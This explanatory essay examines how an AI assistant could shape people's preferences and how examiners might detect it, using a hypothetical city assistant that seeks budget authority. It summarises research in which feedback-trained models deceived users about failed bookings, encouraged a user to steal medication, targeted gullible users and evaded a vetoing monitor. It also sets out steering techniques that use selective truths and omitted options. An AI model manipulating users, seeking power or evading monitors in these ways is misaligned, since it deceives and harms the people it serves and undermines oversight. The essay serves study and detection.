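# How a far more capable AI could shape human preferences, and how to detect it

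## What it means for an AI system to shape a preference

An artificial intelligence (AI) system shapes a preference when it changes what a person prefers, whether or not anyone intended the change. Teachers, advertisers and friends also shape preferences, and much of their influence is welcome. AI systems pose an added difficulty because developers train many of them on people's choices and ratings, which means a system's measured success can depend on preferences that it can change.

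In a hypothetical city, residents use one AI assistant for a year to get bus times, school places, planning notices and local news. Over that year, support for giving the assistant lasting authority over the city budget rises from 40% to 62% of residents, and a vote is coming. The assistant would score higher on the objective its developers gave it if it got this authority. Investigators read the year's conversations and find no false statements or threats. The residents say they thought it over, but it is unclear whether the choice is their own.

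These facts do not settle the question. The assistant may have served the city well, and people who have watched it do so for a year can reasonably want more of the same. Or the year's conversations may have gradually made the council's work seem tedious and the assistant's presence comforting. Both histories lead to the same 62%, but they differ in the preference's provenance, meaning what produced it and who influenced that process.

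### Preferences, value learning and consent

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose some outcomes over others, and it includes the values and feelings behind the ranking. Economists usually infer preferences from choices ("revealed" preferences), while pollsters ask for them ("stated" preferences). Neither method is fully reliable, since people choose imperfectly and the wording of a question can change the answer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that counts any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. By this definition, a resident of the city who has no opinion on municipal finance but feels at ease when the assistant is handling something has a preference, and it will affect how they vote.

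People also hold preferences at different levels. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. One resident might want the budget meetings to stop, want the potholes filled, think of herself as someone who takes part in local politics, and value self-government. A year with the assistant could strengthen her wish for the meetings to stop without changing how much she values self-government, and her vote would show only the combined effect of her preferences. Franklin and colleagues add "meta-preferences", which concern what one would like to want, and "preference-change preferences", which concern how one's wants come about. A resident could be happy to support the assistant and still object to having been led to support it without realizing.

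In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons, and then tune the chatbot to score well with it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) calls learning from such preference data the dominant paradigm for aligning language models with human values. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes what a person does and infers the goals that would explain it.

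The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his approach to AI design on this idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The machine starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it as the two interact. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to the person, even to let the person switch it off. But the third principle treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, and that evidence is less reliable when the machine has influenced the behaviour.

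Consent is agreement that permits an act, such as surgery, that would otherwise wrong the person who agrees. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree far less about which influences count as manipulation (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). In the city vote, residents consent collectively to a lasting transfer of power, which they may be unable to undo if they change their minds next year.

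### Coercion, deception, persuasion and belief change

Coercion can change what a person chooses without changing what they prefer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies AI agents acting on one another, defines coercion as manipulating the incentives attached to a target's options by threatening and imposing penalties. The definition also applies to people. Suppose the assistant announced that districts voting no would wait longest for housing repairs. Residents might then vote yes to avoid the delay, while still preferring the council.

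Deception changes what people believe. Its crudest form is lying, as the assistant in the city would have done if it had reported that the council lost money it never lost. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and talks about recent crashes, all of them real. The investigators' finding therefore clears the assistant of lying, but leaves open whether a year of accurate stories, nearly all about the council's failures, misled readers.

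Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as relying on transparent goals and succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. In the city example, the assistant publishes a case for its authority with cost estimates and states that it stands to gain, and residents check the figures against the city's accounts.

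Ordinary belief change needs no persuader. Suppose a resident who cares about quick road repairs reads in the council's own records that a repair takes fourteen months, and she changes sides on the budget. She still wants the same things from a budget, and she would probably change back if the figure were corrected. Her neighbour's preference, however, has changed, because he used to care who decides the budget and no longer does. Correcting a figure would not make him care again, since a figure wasn't why he stopped.

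Coercion, deception and persuasion are means of influence, whereas preference shaping is an effect. The categories therefore overlap, since a lie can shape a preference and so can a good argument. Whether the result is acceptable depends on a further standard, and theories of autonomy differ on what that standard should be. An endorsed preference is one that its holder, on reflection, accepts as their own under a stated standard. An engineered preference is one that a person holds because a system steered them towards it by means which that standard rules out.

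"Manipulation" is the more familiar word, but its meaning is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and says researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss but people commonly call them manipulative.

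Everyone in the city knows that they are talking to an assistant, and many will know that it may get the budget. But they may not know how a year of small exchanges affected their view of the question. Whether that makes the influence covert depends on which of the competing definitions is used. The neutral term lets an investigator establish that a preference changed, and why, before arguing about whether anyone did wrong.

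### Why satisfied residents are not enough

A system can give people what they want and still fail at its job, as the city's numbers show. Yet *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in both the theory and the practice of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would wish.

If every resident takes a side, success can be measured as the share of residents who get the outcome they prefer. At the start of the year, leaving the budget with the council satisfies 60%. At the end, handing it to the assistant satisfies 62%, so the score has risen by two points even though the outcome has reversed. Judged by residents' preferences at the start of the year, the same handover satisfies 40%. If the assistant could push support to 95%, the handover would score 95%, regardless of how the assistant gained that support. Kanwal and Tran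 conclude more generally that satisfaction of expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what people come to want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a system could shape a person's preferences without ill will on anyone's part. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than urging her to adopt better habits, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her when she made the first request.

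Scoring the system against the preferences people had at the start would remove Alice's problem but create another. The same paper describes a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a related result from a model of a population, which fared worse the more strongly assistants anchored to users' past preferences. Updating the assistant's picture of its users faster might offset the damage, and the result depends on the model's assumptions. Still, some residents may have been wrong a year ago, so the 40% has no more automatic authority than the 62%.

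### Side effect, instruction or goal

An AI system can shape preferences without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good score, so if irritated residents give good ratings to remarks that make the council look slow, the assistant will produce more of them. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on training language models for users' approval, reports that fairly extreme manipulation can emerge from an objective as simple as getting a thumbs-up. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that language models may also pick up manipulative habits by imitating the text they learn from. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe a loop in recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see next. Popular items get more exposure, users come to like what they are shown, and they grow more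 alike and easier to predict. The systems' owners profit from that predictability even where nobody planned it.

When an AI shapes preferences on an operator's orders, the wrong is more familiar. For example, the firm that runs the city's assistant wants the budget contract, so it tells the assistant to bring up its own financial skills whenever a resident mentions spending. Here the assistant is serving a goal that belongs to the people at the firm.

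The remaining possibility is a system that pursues a goal of its own and influences voters as a means to it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether such a system has an inner life, and they add that designers stay responsible either way. Philosophers have not settled on the vocabulary, and *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter in a book on online manipulation, tentatively favours changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines.

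All three explanations could account for the same sentences in the city's records, but they lead to different predictions. One test, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues take from earlier work on identifying agents, is whether a system adapts when its actions would affect the world differently. Suppose the city cancelled the vote and let the council grant the authority. An assistant that had picked up a habit from residents' ratings would carry on much as before, at least until someone retrained it. An assistant planning to gain the authority would start trying to influence the councillors. An operator might also order that change, so the instructions need checking as well. The remedies differ too, since changing the training signal would not stop a firm from wanting a contract.

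### Where the concern came from

Russell wrote in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Ashton and Franklin quote, that a recommendation algorithm learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its own reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says one open problem for his own approach is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He also states without qualification that content-selection algorithms learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, which goes further than the public evidence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find the spread of angry posts and clickbait consistent with such learning, but they name other likely causes, and outside researchers can rarely examine the platforms' systems to check.

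Two papers published in 2022 made this worry a research question. Ashton and Franklin observed that once a system learns from users repeatedly, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned something about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Their slides call it impossible to know whether the system is doing a very good job or has changed its users until it appears to. That seems right for anyone who looks only at the system's own records, but it is too strong if users can be compared with similar people who never used the system.

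In the other paper, Franklin and colleagues called for a new field, "Preference Science". They argued that behaviour and preference cause each other, so whoever changes what people do for long enough also changes what they want. This challenges a common defence of nudges, the small changes to how options appear that steer people without removing any option, which holds that nudges influence only behaviour. They distinguished preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and asked for experiments that measure preferences. They described causes of preference change but did not estimate the size of their effects. Experiments have since begun to appear. In one, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), conversations of up to ten minutes with a chatbot instructed not to advocate any value temporarily shifted people's value priorities.

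### The order of the judgement

Someone judging the city vote can start by asking whether the assistant gains from a change in what residents want. The case stipulates that it does, but with a real system somebody has to check. A gain matters little unless the assistant can also influence people, whether through what they notice or through what they feel and repeatedly do, and that influence may still be too weak to produce a 22-point shift in a year. Even if it is strong enough, the new preference may still be the residents' own. To decide whether it is, the judge needs a standard, stated before anyone looks at the result, and then a measurement of how much of the shift came from the assistant and in which direction it went. Nobody can tell from a citywide figure which residents hold an engineered preference, so individual preferences need a separate test. The last questions are whether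 an AI system may learn from these preferences as evidence of what people value, and whether the city may treat the vote as consent.

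## Checking whether the system gains from changing what people want

The examiner first has to find out whether the city's assistant does better when residents' preferences change. The case stipulates that the assistant would score higher with authority over the budget, but it could have gained that authority without influencing anyone if support would have climbed to 62% even with the assistant only giving out bus times. The examiner therefore has to compare the assistant's best course of action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper supplied the cases of Alice and Charlie, worked out a formal way to make that comparison.

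### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, which amounts to assuming that the preferences of the person behind it never change.

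Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world. In the city, a state might record which repairs are outstanding and how many weeks remain before the vote.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
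- A is the set of actions, here the replies the assistant could give.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. A reply can therefore change the resident as well as the world.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on a step. There is one such function for every θ, and two of them can disagree about the same step. A resident might give a reply 3 points in January and the identical reply 8 in December.

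Total reward is therefore undefined until someone decides which version of the person scores each step. Often nobody decides, and the training method settles it by default. A recommender that counts clicks takes each click from the user as they are at that moment. It maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) for t = 0 to H − 1, where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. (They compare it with seven other objectives, which matter later for value learning.)

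We need a baseline to say that a system influenced someone. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of the person's cognitive states under this policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

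This incentive exists only if every one of the best policies changes the person's course. If even one leaves it as it was, the system can get its top score without influence and has no incentive in this sense. Suppose that support in the city would have stayed at 40% without the assistant's influence, and that only a majority vote can transfer the budget. Then, threats and fraud aside, every policy that wins the assistant its authority has to change what residents think or want, so the incentive exists. If support would have reached 62% regardless, the assistant could also win that authority by doing nothing, so there is no incentive. It is hard to define "doing nothing" for an assistant that people consult every day, and the same problem arises when measuring the shift.

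### When influence starts to pay

In the main example, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either expose him to them, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. As a believer, he values being left alone at −100 and exposure at 100.

At the first step Bob still has his original preferences, so exposure scores −100. By the second step he is a believer and scores the next exposure at 100, which brings the total to 0. Leaving him alone for two steps would have earned 20, so influence is still behind. The third step adds another 100, which puts influence ahead by 100 to 30.

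| Steps that count | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it influences him throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000 |

Compared with doing nothing, the first exposure loses 110 and each later one gains 90, so two later exposures are enough to recover the loss. All of the gain comes from Bob's scores after the change. His original self would have given −100 to each of the three exposures, including the two after he became a believer, for a total of −300.

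The assistant in the city would have the same incentive if its ratings followed a similar pattern. Suppose it remarks on how dull council meetings are and loses six rating points that month, because people came for bus times. Each month afterwards it gains one extra point from residents who have begun to find it better company than the council. It is one point behind after six months, moves ahead in the eighth, and is five points ahead after twelve.

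Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a class of cases like these. The person has two possible cognitive states, actions have deterministic effects, and one particular action moves the person permanently from the first state to the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. The intuition is the same as in Bob's case, where the initial loss of reward is fixed while the advantage keeps adding up. Bob himself falls just outside the theorem, because doing nothing returns him to his original state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, so an examiner has to work that out for the system at hand.

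Training only on short periods prevents some kinds of influence but not all. A system cannot learn a ten-step scheme from three-step episodes, but it can still learn influence that raises its reward immediately. In the clickbait example, a recommender chooses at each step between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait brings more immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers the reward from everything the recommender shows afterward. A recommender with a one-step horizon serves the clickbait because its objective excludes the later effects of lost trust. A longer horizon includes them and makes ordinary news the better choice. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They add that longer horizons could also let a system learn other strategies, such as building an addictive habit, though their example of that is hypothetical.

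A known end date brings the problem back even for a far-sighted system. On the last step that counts, no later loss of trust can lower the score, so clickbait becomes advantageous again. If the city's assistant isn't scored after the vote, it can sacrifice residents' goodwill in the final week without lowering its score.

The incentive can also switch on or off more than once as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence gives the higher total only when the system counts between 6 and 15 steps, so a test over 3 steps and another over 20 would both find no incentive to influence.

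Simulations with more complicated users gave broadly similar results. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a recommender that maximised long-run engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single spot. A short-sighted recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree. On the paper's measure of unwanted shift, the long-horizon system was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a system trained with a penalty for such shifts. The simulated users followed an existing model of preference change, so these percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real people.

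### Training language models on users' approval

A theoretical incentive to change what people want would matter less if models rarely learned to act on it in ordinary training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training language models to please their users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost every setting. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by language models, which were told to rate replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The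 conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered four kinds of use.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four, within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats the model learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.
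- In the booking task the booking tool always failed, and users could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the users went ahead.
- On political questions the model had flattered users from the start, and it came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

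Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Current assistants are far more capable than any of these models.

So far every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reran the therapy task with a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would rate harmful replies highly. These users' profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else sound advice.

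The model learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not describe them as "gullible". In one variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned even faster to target the users who liked red. In another variant, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

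If the assistant behaved badly only towards 2% of residents, city investigators who read the records of 100 randomly chosen residents would have about a 13% chance of missing all of those affected. Targeting on that scale could decide a close vote, but it could not account for a shift of 22 points.

The safeguards did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in examples from standard safety training, up to 75% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. The researchers also had a second language model veto harmful conversations before the first model could learn from them. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, the vetoes stopped the lies, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. This happened even though the researchers had told the vetoing model that users could not see the tool fail and that hiding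 the error counted as deception.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. In the therapy task, safety training improved the scores, but the harm remained. A good benchmark result for the city's assistant would therefore be weak evidence of how it treats the few residents whose ratings it can game.

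It is less clear how much of this carries over to real preferences. Williams and colleagues call what they found feedback gaming, and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to what people value. A user pleased by a false booking confirmation has the same preferences as before. They also concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a feedback rule under which harmful choices made users happier afterwards. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how common it is. As outside support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive, but a handful of cases cannot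 separate the effect of the training from the effects of everything else about those platforms.

The experiments are also weak evidence that long horizons increase harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues extended training to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not rise significantly above its level at one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect the effect to grow as methods improve. They may be right, but until someone shows it, the case for worrying about long horizons in language models rests on the theory.

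### A system with a goal of its own

In these experiments the reward came from the user's own reaction. The city's assistant may instead score well whenever it controls the budget, whatever anyone thinks of it. In the notation above, its reward would then depend on the state s, which records who holds the budget, and not on θ. Residents' preferences would still affect its reward indirectly, because they affect the vote and the vote decides the next state, so influencing those preferences would be a means of controlling the budget.

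The two kinds of system would probably leave different traces. A system that trains on ratings has an incentive to please whoever rates it, whether or not that person votes, and no incentive to change minds unless doing so earns better ratings. A system seeking the budget would accept poor ratings if that won votes. It would concentrate on undecided residents who are likely to vote, and would make little effort to gain more support once a majority was safe, though a system planning under uncertainty would aim for a margin. These predictions are based on the incentives alone. An assistant whose operator told it to win the vote would leave much the same traces as a system seeking the budget.

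A model's written reasoning may not reveal its goals. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a scratchpad, a space for reasoning that users do not see, and pressed it to explain its motives. For a user addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". Far more often, it justified harmful advice as good for the user. Both look like strategies, but earlier research had found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent. Their models had learned to manipulate from ratings alone, so the results can be explained without any goal beyond high ratings.

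### What an incentive leaves open

Finding an influence incentive does not show that a system intends anything. Carroll and colleagues deliberately define the term broadly enough to include side effects, because accidental influence can be as harmful as deliberate influence. For example, they imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour happens to change people, it has an influence incentive under their definition, even though it was selected without regard to its effect on them. An examiner who wants to establish intent needs other evidence, such as how the assistant behaves when the route to the budget changes.

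The existence of the incentive also doesn't establish whether the influence is bad. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues apply the numbers from Bob's case to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she values at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she values at −100 until she is energised and at 100 afterwards. The two cases are mathematically identical, so judging the influence requires considerations from outside the model. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and welcome what happens to Diana, though some would also object to the nudging as paternalistic.

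The change may not even be to a preference, because θ also covers beliefs and moods. A resident who believes a wrong figure about road repairs and a neighbour who has stopped caring who runs the budget both count as influenced. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for learning rewards cannot separate preferences from beliefs and moods.

Even if a system has an incentive to change what people want, it may not have learned to do so. An assistant with nothing to gain can still change people, simply because they talk to it every day.

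### Questions for the examiner

The examiner should begin with what the training rewarded, which may differ from what the firm says the assistant is for. Training could reward ratings, return visits, time spent in conversation or control of the budget, and each gives the system something different to gain from residents. The examiner should also check how the firm chose between versions. A firm that keeps the version residents like best is optimising for their approval, even if no training step uses a rating. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version of their model with the highest ratings, reasoning that a developer would also choose it.

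Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted, meaning that it counts only immediate rewards. A firm may train on single replies, but if it retrains every month on ratings from residents whom last month's version has already influenced, it creates a loop much longer than one reply. Even true short-sightedness protects only people whose preferences have not yet changed. A system with a one-step horizon would leave the original Bob alone, because exposing him would reduce its reward by 100. If Bob were already a believer, it would keep exposing him, because that would add 100 to its reward and stopping would subtract 100.

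Whose judgement produces the score can matter more than the horizon. Suppose that Bob scores the whole episode at the end, with whatever views he holds by then. After a single exposure he is a believer and scores it 100, but after a single step of being left alone he scores it 10. Influence now raises the score from the first step, with no initial loss to recover. Carroll and colleagues think the usual method of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this, since people judge an answer after reading it. A satisfaction survey in the city the week after the vote would have the same defect. Rescoring the year with the values residents held at the start is a useful check, because any part of the assistant's gain that disappears depended on residents having changed.

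The last question is who benefits. User ratings cost a provider nothing to collect, and satisfied users tend to come back, so a firm can profit from an incentive to influence users even if it never designed one. In the city, the firm would also gain a budget contract. Profiting does not make the firm guilty, because a bus company also profits when people come to like buses. But it gives the examiner a reason to request the firm's instructions to the assistant and its criteria for choosing between versions. The examiner also has reason to ask whether anyone at the firm would have lost money if support had stayed at 40%.

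## Looking for steering through attention

An assistant that gains from a change in what residents want still needs a way to bring the change about. The investigators in the city found no false statements, so the examiner should look next at what the true ones brought to residents' attention. People who judge a complicated question use the considerations that come to mind, and an assistant that they consult every day affects which ones do. (It could also work through emotional appeals and habit, which leave different traces.)

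### Steering with true statements

Suppose a resident asks in October how well the council repairs roads. The assistant could select the one repair that took fourteen months and skip forty that took two weeks. It could put the delay first and the flood that caused it last. It could frame the record as "one repair in ten is late" when "nine in ten are on time" is equally true. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which such framing affected choices even though the odds were identical: people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate.

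Over a year, the assistant could also repeat the story of the delay whenever anyone mentions a road. And it could omit facts, such as that residents can vote out councillors but not the assistant.

Defaults and choice sets act on the choice itself. A default is whatever happens if a person does nothing. If the city's app opens its budget page with "let the assistant decide" already ticked, residents who are busy or unsure will tend to leave it ticked. A choice set is the list of options a person considers. Residents who have heard of only two options may not think to ask for a third.

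### How a change of weight reverses a choice

Salience is how strongly a feature or option draws attention when a person judges or chooses. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer have developed a theory of choice based on it since 2012. In their theory, a feature stands out when it differs by a large proportion from the average of the options on offer, and people then give it extra weight. In one of their examples, a shop sells a French wine for $20 and an Australian one for $10. The price stands out because the French wine costs twice as much, so the shopper buys the Australian. At a restaurant, both wines cost $40 more. The gap is still $10, but the difference between $60 and $50 hardly stands out, so the same person orders the French wine for its quality.

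The city vote can be written as a sum of this kind. Residents score each option out of 10 on competence (how well the budget would be managed) and control (how easily residents could correct or replace whoever manages it). Leaving the budget with the council scores 5 on competence and 9 on control, while handing it over scores 9 and 3. If w is the weight on competence and 1 − w the weight on control, the total score is 5w + 9(1 − w) for leaving it with the council and 9w + 3(1 − w) for handing it over.

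| Weight on competence | Keeping control | Handing over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

The choice flips at a weight of 0.6, although the facts stay the same. A resident whose weight moves from 0.5 to 0.7 still believes that the assistant would manage the money better by four points and that residents would lose most of their control, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in her beliefs.

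Small changes in weight could decide the vote. Suppose all residents give the options these scores, and their weights on competence follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average weight has to be about 0.57 for 40% of them to favour the handover, and about 0.63 for 62% to favour it. An average increase of about 0.06 would therefore account for the whole 22-point shift. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the increase would have to be about 0.11.

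Salience theory also predicts which feature should stand out here. One of its formulas divides the gap between an option's score and the average score by the sum of those two scores. The average is 7 for competence and 6 for control. The formula gives 0.17 on competence and 0.20 on control for keeping control, and 0.13 and 0.33 for handing over. Control has the higher result for both options, so a resident who compares them side by side should notice it more, which favours the council. If residents nonetheless give competence a weight of 0.7, they may simply care about it that much, but the examiner should also check whether a year of conversations kept the side-by-side comparison from coming up.

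The assistant might also steer residents by leaving out an option, without changing the weights. Suppose the council could keep the final say while the assistant drafts the budget, and residents would score this arrangement 8 on both features. Its total would be 8.0 at any weight, which beats both other options in every row of the table. Handing over would win only if the weight on competence exceeded 0.83. An assistant that never mentioned this arrangement would remove the option most residents would have chosen, without saying anything untrue about the other two.

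### What experiments have measured

Search rankings come closest to the arithmetic above, because an experimenter can reorder pages without changing a word in them. Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* that, across five experiments in two countries, biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the test in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, using the 2015 contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband to lead the United Kingdom. The participants, most of them American, had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that listed the same 30 real web pages for everyone. One group saw the pages that most favoured Cameron first, another saw those that most favoured Miliband first, and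 a third saw the two kinds alternate. In the two biased groups, the number of people backing the candidate favoured by their rankings rose by 39.0%.

That figure measures growth in a candidate's supporters, so if half of a group backed him at the start, a 39.0% rise would move about 20 people in every hundred. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds gains for rival candidates, though a real search engine could favour only one of them. She recalculated the results of the 2015 paper's experiment in India, where participants knew the candidates and took part just before a real election. By her calculation, the ranking shifted between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate.

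Her criticism is more about the size of the effect than whether it exists. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found similar shifts on topics other than elections, after screening out people with strong views. When the topic was whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 124 of the 246 people in the biased groups chose the favoured view before searching and 155 chose it afterwards, a rise of about 13 percentage points. The city's residents are more like the Indian voters because they know their council, but they were exposed for a year rather than for one search.

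The order of search results seems to matter because it affects what people read. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) tested a measure of bias in that order. The measure helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. A chatbot has an advantage over a search engine in shaping opinion because it puts its selection directly in the reply, where people see it without clicking.

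Writing assistants can influence people while they are working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Their answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's side.

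A 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues helps explain why. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in all (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing while a language model suggested phrases in favour of it. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their views shifted too. For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, and found shifts on topics such as the death penalty and fracking.

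The suggestions may have worked through attention, by making one side's arguments easier to recall. Williams-Ceci also mentions that people may adjust their views to fit what they have just written. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the city case. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as mayor and divide a city budget among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each person submitted a first budget to a chatbot, discussed it and then submitted a final one. The chatbot had been instructed to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points of the budget and welfare by 2.7, and raised veterans'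 services by 5.5 and public safety by 3.0. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants sent about five messages on average.

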